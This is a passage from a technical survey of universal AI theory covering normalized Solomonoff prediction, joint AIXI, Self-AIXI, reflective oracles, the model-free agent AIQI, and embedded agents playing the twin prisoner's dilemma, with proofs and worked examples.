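Lattimore and colleagues note that, despite this failure, the probability of the correct bit stays above some positive constant, while that of the wrong bit becomes negligible by comparison. A predictor that always guesses the likelier bit would therefore eventually stop making mistakes. But an agent that treats the missing probability as death would repeatedly estimate a substantial risk of death from a harmless machine, whereas AIXI's estimate of that risk tends to zero for the actions it takes.

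### What normalization repairs

Solomonoff's normalization, the rescaling mentioned earlier, removes the probability of stopping. If the correct percept has probability 0.2, the wrong one 0.001, and stopping 0.799, normalization raises the probability of the correct percept to 0.995.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictor learns every computable sub-pattern, whatever the rest of the sequence is. They assume a computable rule that either predicts the next bit or declines to, and is right whenever it predicts. If the rule predicts infinitely often, the normalized probability of the correct bit at those positions tends to 1.

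The proof compares the weight of programs that print a wrong bit with the weight of those that print the right one. The rule can detect the first wrong bit in a program's output, so the proof can cut the output off there. After this cut, the programs that print a given finite string x and then stop have total weight at most about $2^{-K(x)}$. Changing the last bit of x hardly changes its complexity, so about the same bound holds with the complexity of the correct string in place of $K(x)$. But Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky had shown in 2010 that along every infinite sequence, the universal probability of the first n bits becomes arbitrarily large compared with $2^{-K}$ for those bits. The wrong bit's share of the weight therefore tends to zero.

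Wyeth and Hutter apply this theorem to agents. If a deterministic environment in AIXI's class never stops on a given action sequence, the normalized joint predictor learns to predict the environment's percepts on that sequence, even if an adversary chose the actions. Normalization makes the distribution no longer lower semicomputable, but Lattimore and colleagues point out that it doesn't make prediction harder, because the conditional probabilities are only limit computable either way.

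The theorem does not cover noisy environments such as the slot machines, where no rule predicts every reward correctly. Lattimore and colleagues left this case open, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to it. No rate of convergence is known either. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that the total error might be at most a constant times the complexity of the rule, but they expect a proof to need a different method.

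### Would joint AIXI ever choose these actions?

The negative theorem concerns the predictor, and joint AIXI may never produce the action sequences on which the predictor fails. In the echo environment, for example, the best policy always chooses action 1. This generates an infinite sequence of ones, which is computable, so $\xi_J$ would learn to predict it. The sequence in the proof is incomputable and contains many zeros, and the agent misses a reward at each zero. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

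The positive theorem is limited too, because, like on-policy convergence for AIXI, it covers only percepts that follow the actions taken.

Wyeth and Hutter also conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint predictor, because using actions as evidence should sometimes improve prediction. This conjecture and the question about noisy environments appear to be still open. Their theorems follow easily from the work on selected bits, and they expect that advances in algorithmic information theory could strengthen the theorems substantially.

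### Two other ways to use joint hypotheses

Joint AIXI first mixes the joint hypotheses and then turns the mixture into an environment. Wyeth and Hutter describe the reverse order as arguably more natural:

$$\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\text{env}(\lambda)(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

For the two slot-machine hypotheses, env removes the action probabilities before mixing. This gives the ordinary mixture, in which *a* has value 0.55. In general, only percepts change the weights in this mixture.

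The new mixture dominates both of the others because both are among its members. Joint AIXI's predictor is a member because $\xi_J$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. AIXI's mixture is a member because env recovers it from the joint hypothesis formed by pairing it with any computable policy that gives every action positive probability. The new mixture therefore gives some weight to evidential predictions, but updates that weight according to how well they predict percepts for the actions supplied. It also avoids the failure on the echo environment, because the lower bound w(μ) for AIXI's mixture also holds for the new one, up to a constant factor.

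Joint AIXI updates only on its current action, not on the actions it intends to take later. Hutter's 2005 book contains another alternative, a mixture that Wyeth and Hutter interpret, when it is combined with the iterative value function, as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance. They report, as an unpublished result, that the mixture violates the chronological condition.

The slot machines show how updating on a plan can cause this problem. Suppose that under each hypothesis in the first pair of joint hypotheses, the probability of *a* stays the same from step to step. Conditional on the plan *a*, *a*, environment 1 has weight 81/82, and the first press pays with probability 0.794. Conditional on *a*, *b*, the evidence from the two actions cancels, and that probability is 0.55. The probability of the first percept thus depends on the second action, which the agent has not yet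 taken.

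## Agents with a model of their own policy

Joint AIXI predicts its own future actions but does not use these predictions when it plans. Like AIXI, it searches through everything it could do later and assumes that it will act optimally. An agent can avoid this search by predicting what it will do later and choosing only its next action. Game-playing systems such as MuZero do this in part, by training a policy to imitate the results of their search and using it to guide later searches.

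### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), take this idea to its limit. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a separate mixture ζ over policies, with prior weights ω(π):

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_\pi\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}).$$

Percepts update the weights of the environments, and the agent's actions update the weights of the policies. At each step, Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest $Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t},a)$, the value of taking $a$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts.

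This one-step choice can become full planning because ζ learns from the actions it helps to choose. Suppose ζ at first predicts random actions. The agent then picks the next action that would be best if it acted randomly afterwards. Once ζ has learned this behaviour, the agent picks the next action that would be best if it also chose sensibly at the following step, which amounts to planning two steps ahead. Further learning extends the plan to three steps, and so on. In experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

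*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) corrects one of the original formulas for $Q_\xi^\zeta$, which does not update ζ on the action under consideration. Suppose ζ gives equal weight to "always *a*" and "always *b*" on the two slot machines, with two steps left. If the agent presses *a*, it should expect to press *a* again, for a total of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1. The faulty formula gives 1.125 because it still assigns each action probability 1/2 at the second step.

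### When one-step choices converge to AIXI

Write $\pi_S$ for Self-AIXI's policy. The main theorem is that, for every environment μ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_S}\big[V_\xi^*(h_{<t})-V_\xi^{\pi_S}(h_{<t})\big]\to 0,$$

so under the mixture ξ, Self-AIXI's value approaches that of AIXI. The theorem assumes geometric discounting, a class of policies that includes $\pi_S$ itself, and a condition called "sensible off-policy".

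The proof exchanges the roles of policy and environment in the earlier merging argument, which shows that ζ learns to predict the agent's actions. After enough time, the best action is therefore worth at most a small amount β more than acting as ζ predicts. Let Δ(h) be the shortfall $V_\xi^*(h)-V_\xi^\zeta(h)$. Then

$$\Delta(h)\le\beta+\gamma\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae).\quad\dagger$$

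The maximizing action may be one the agent rarely takes, and ζ may poorly predict what the agent would do after it. The off-policy condition is that the expected shortfall after any such action is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's usual actions, where 1 + α < 1/γ. Applying this inequality repeatedly bounds the expected shortfall by β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), which is about 18β for γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05.

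A simplified example shows how the condition can fail. A player repeatedly plays a three-step game on the slot machines, each time with a new machine that is equally likely to be environment 1 or 2. The player counts only the current game's rewards. Its self-model learns separately for each situation in the game, and starts by predicting that the two actions are equally likely in every situation.

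The best plan starts with *a* and is worth 1.8355. But if two coin tosses follow, starting with *a* is worth 0.55 + 1.15 = 1.70 and starting with *b* is worth 1.75, so the player presses *b* and keeps pressing it for the same reason. The self-model learns that the player keeps pressing *b*, which raises the value of starting with *b* to 1.8. It never learns what the player would do after pressing *a*, so the value of *a* stays at 1.70. The shortfall is 0 after *b* and about 0.136 after *a*, so no α satisfies the condition.

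Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in exotic classes. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has proved it for any combination of classes, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

Two other theorems need additional assumptions. The theorem that Self-AIXI matches AIXI's value in the true environment μ requires that the mixture also learn to predict what would happen under AIXI's policy, even though Self-AIXI's own actions generate the history. The theorem that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing requires that the value of ζ approach that of policies that succeed in every environment of the class. Catt and colleagues leave open whether any interesting classes meet this requirement.

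### The grain-of-truth problem

The assumption that ζ's class includes $\pi_S$ is hard to satisfy. Adding a missing $\pi_S$ to the class changes ζ, which changes the action values and possibly $\pi_S$ itself, so the new policy may again lie outside the class.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer encountered the same problem in game theory in 1993, when they studied players who each have a prior over the others' policies and respond optimally to it. If every prior gives some weight to the others' actual policies, the players learn to predict each other, and in a repeated game their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. But each player's best policy depends on its prior, so the priors have to give weight to policies that are best responses to such priors.

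Small classes can meet this requirement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players repeat the game and consider only policies that cooperate until some time t (possibly infinite) or until anyone defects, and defect from then on. For any prior over these policies, one of them is a best response. However, this class works only for a single, known game.

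### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, make much larger classes possible. Given a randomized program T that can consult the same oracle, an input x and a probability p, the oracle answers "yes" if T outputs 1 on x with probability above p and "no" if that probability is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so that answer would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers "yes" with probability ½, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and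 the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. If a program might never halt, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs and answers according to the resulting probabilities.

The oracle also resolves ties between actions, which earlier could stop a program from settling on a choice. To compare actions α and β, an agent can ask about a program that outputs 1 with probability

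$$\tfrac12\big(1+V_\nu^*(h\alpha)-V_\nu^*(h\beta)\big).$$

This probability exceeds ½ exactly when α is better. In a tie the answer may be random, but then both actions are optimal.

Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all policies that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can compute. This class contains every computable policy and a best response to each environment that such a program can estimate. It also contains a mixture ζ whose probabilities are at least a fixed multiple of those of each policy in the class.

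Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this approach in 2016 for players who use Thompson sampling. They proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable. With such an oracle, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1, even if the players know neither the game nor that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues think the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, which concerns Bayes-optimal players in a known repeated game. They also prove that play in this case comes arbitrarily close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

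In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. A Bayes-optimal player does not need to randomize, yet the theorem implies that impatient players approach fair coin tosses. They can do so because the oracle can make the values of both sides exactly equal and then break the tie at random. John Nachbar had proved that no class can meet several natural requirements at once. The oracle class violates the requirement that, roughly, every randomized policy has a deterministic counterpart in the class that chooses only actions the randomized policy takes with at least some fixed probability.

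The same construction works for Self-AIXI. If ξ and ζ are mixtures of this kind for environments and policies that use the same oracle, then ζ's class contains a version of Self-AIXI that breaks ties with the oracle. This satisfies the assumption about $\pi_S$ but not the off-policy condition. In games, all players must share an oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people but more reasonable for a single agent that models itself and its environment.

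### Predicting returns instead of percepts

*A Model-Free Universal AI* removes the environment model too. Its agent, AIQI, predicts its own return, defined as the discounted reward over the next H steps, normalized and rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to compute the expected return of each available action. With probability τ it acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected return.

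The return from a step is known only after H steps, so AIQI cannot yet learn from its latest actions. It uses N ≥ H mixtures in rotation, each used for every N-th step. By the time a mixture is used again, the returns from all its earlier steps are complete.

AIQI needs a grain of truth as well: each mixture must include the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, which depends on the mixtures. Reflective oracles again provide suitable classes. Given this condition, one can choose the parameters for any ε > 0 so that, in every environment μ of the class,

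$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\big(V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\text{AIQI}}(h_{<t})\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability one}.$$

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to act at random once in 1,000 steps, look 66 steps ahead, round returns to thousandths, and use 104 mixtures. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility result for strong asymptotic optimality does not rule this out, because it covers only deterministic policies.

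The random actions replace the off-policy condition. With two actions, AIQI takes any given sequence of m actions with probability at least $(\tau/2)^m$. If its predictions under its own policy have an error of at most β, the error along that sequence is therefore at most of order $\beta(2/\tau)^m$. Discounting makes rewards beyond some m negligible, and β tends to zero, so the predictions eventually become good enough for every plan up to that length. This step uses the external policy assumption, because it applies what the agent observed during random actions to a policy that would take them deliberately. The proof also gives no useful time scale, since with the parameters above it requires β to be below $10^{-129}$.

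The paper argues that the 2023 proof for Self-AIXI rests on unjustified assumptions, and repairs it in the same way. If Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small fixed probability, and both mixtures have a grain of truth, it too is asymptotically ε-optimal. In the three-step game, the player learns from occasional random presses of *a* that it repeats *a* after a reward and switches to *b* after a failure. The value of starting with *a* then rises to about 1.8355, and the player starts to explore.

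This guarantee is stronger than matching AIXI, which may stop exploring too early. The drawback is that an agent that never stops taking random actions eventually falls into any trap it keeps getting the chance to enter through a fixed sequence of actions.

AIQI is not self-optimizing in the way AIXI is. Suppose action *b* leads to a return of ½, while action *a* leads to a second choice between a return of 1 and a return of 0. If AIQI learns from the history of a player who always chose the return of 0 after *a*, it predicts a return of 0 for *a* and prefers *b*. AIXI would learn from the percepts what each action does and plan a better second choice.

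### Beliefs over universes

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single mixture over universes, the paper's term for joint hypotheses λ. A universe may contain other agents. The embedded Bayes-optimal agent plans with the joint mixture $\xi_J$, as joint AIXI does. A one-step version, like Self-AIXI, uses the mixture to predict its own later actions.

Self-AIXI's beliefs are independent, so its own action is evidence about its policy but not about its environment. Embedded agents usually have coupled beliefs, in which an action can be evidence about both. For a universe made up of policy π and environment ν, the paper measures the coupling by

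$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

In the earlier example with two joint slot-machine hypotheses of weight ½ each, w(π) and w(ν) are also ½, so S is 1 bit. The standard bound on total prediction error is $-\log_2 w(\lambda)$, which is 1 bit for the coupled prior and 2 bits for independent beliefs with the same w(π) and w(ν). The actual errors may be equal, since the two mixtures can make identical predictions. Averaged over the coupled prior, the coupled mixture's error is never larger than the independent mixture's.

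The paper defends coupled beliefs by arguing that similar agents are common. Several AI systems may come from one base model, and organisms share genes. Similar agents tend to behave alike in similar situations, so an agent can use its knowledge of itself to predict the others.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

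Let s be the probability that the opponent is a copy, and suppose that an opponent who is not a copy cooperates with probability c, whatever the agent does. If its own action is evidence about a copy's action, the agent expects

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cooperate:}\quad & 2s+(1-s)\,2c\\
\text{defect:}\quad & s+(1-s)(1+2c).
\end{aligned}$$

The difference is 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates when s exceeds ½. An agent with independent beliefs assigns the opponent the same chance of cooperating whether the agent cooperates or defects. Defecting then always gains 1 over cooperating, just as taking both boxes always gains the smaller prize in the causal analysis of Newcomb's problem.

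The agent can also discover the similarity by playing. Suppose two identical agents repeat the game and each counts only the current round's reward. Each initially assigns 20% probability to the other being a copy and 80% to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior as its own. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from this prior defects in all of the first $k$ rounds against a defector, and suppose $m_k=0.1+0.9\times 2^{-k}$. Then $k$ rounds of mutual defection have probability $m_k$ if the players are copies and $m_k^2$ if they are independent.

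| rounds of mutual defection so far | $m_k$ | probability of a copy | next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round onward. If their initial probability of facing a copy were 5%, they would defect forever, because $m_k$ never falls below 0.1, which keeps that probability below 35%. The paper argues that a preference for simple universes supports a high initial probability, since a universe with two copies has a description only about half as long as that of a universe with two unrelated agents of similar complexity.

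A standard Bayesian agent could also cooperate without coupled beliefs. If it gave a large weight to an environment in which the opponent's move copies its own, the same calculation would make it cooperate. However, it would wrongly believe that its move causes the opponent's. Simplicity also supports a large weight on this special environment less than it supports a large weight on the two agents being copies of each other.

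### Equilibria of embedded agents

Policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's policy is optimal under its own mixture over universes and that mixture correctly predicts what the agent will experience. In an ε-equilibrium, the predictions may be off by at most ε. Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the single game.

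The convergence theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which each agent observes all actions and knows its own reward function. It has two conditions:

- *Grain of truth*: each agent's mixture is at least a fixed multiple of the actual history distribution, which includes the agent's own policy.
- *Grain of uncertainty*: each mixture gives every history and action a positive probability, so the agent can evaluate actions it does not take.

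For every ε > 0, there is then a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. The proof again uses merging. In general environments, where agents see different percepts, a similar theorem holds for a version of the equilibrium that treats their past histories as private, correlated information.

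In these general environments, being in equilibrium guarantees little about how well the agents perform. Any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, each agent may believe that any deviation from its policy would lead to disaster, as under a dogmatic prior. The same holds for standard Bayesian agents and the corresponding subjective version of Nash equilibrium.

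The paper extends the convergence theorem to agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on their self-model after that. This extension requires the off-policy condition, which becomes unnecessary if the number of steps grows without bound.

The universal version of the theory needs a class of universes that includes all computable ones and those containing the theory's own embedded agents. Reflective oracles provide one such class. The paper constructs another with a reflective universal inductor, an oracle that answers questions about the universal mixture over programs that use the oracle. With this oracle, programs that never halt add no arbitrary probability to the mixture. However, all agents must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which rules out planning over an infinite horizon.

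### Value and optimality with a self-model

| notion | independent beliefs (Self-AIXI) | coupled beliefs (embedded agents) |
|---|---|---|
| value of the agent's actual policy | unchanged | unchanged |
| Bellman optimality equation | holds for ξ | holds for the environment extracted from $\xi_J$ |
| own action is no evidence about the environment | holds | fails |
| agent learns the true value of its own policy | needs a grain of truth for environments | needs a grain of truth for universes, including the agent's policy |
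| long-run standard | optimal value in μ, within ε if the agent keeps acting at random | equilibrium |

The last row changes because asymptotic optimality compares the agent with other policies in the same true environment. Each cooperating twin's environment includes the other twin's policy. With that policy held fixed, defecting would give a reward of 3 in the current round instead of 2, so the cooperating agent is not even approximately optimal by the usual standard. AIQI agents approach a Nash equilibrium, so two copies that care almost only about the current round would eventually defect nearly all the time, each receiving a reward of about 1 per round.

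The paper's alternative standard, the embedded equilibrium, needs an explicit assumption about what would happen if an agent deviated. This assumption comes from a probability distribution over allowed universes that is known to all agents. If the distribution contains only universes in which the twins act alike, an agent that considers defecting must expect the other to defect too, so cooperation is optimal. In repeated games where the agents share a mixture and meet the two conditions above, their play comes arbitrarily close to that of an ε-embedded equilibrium.
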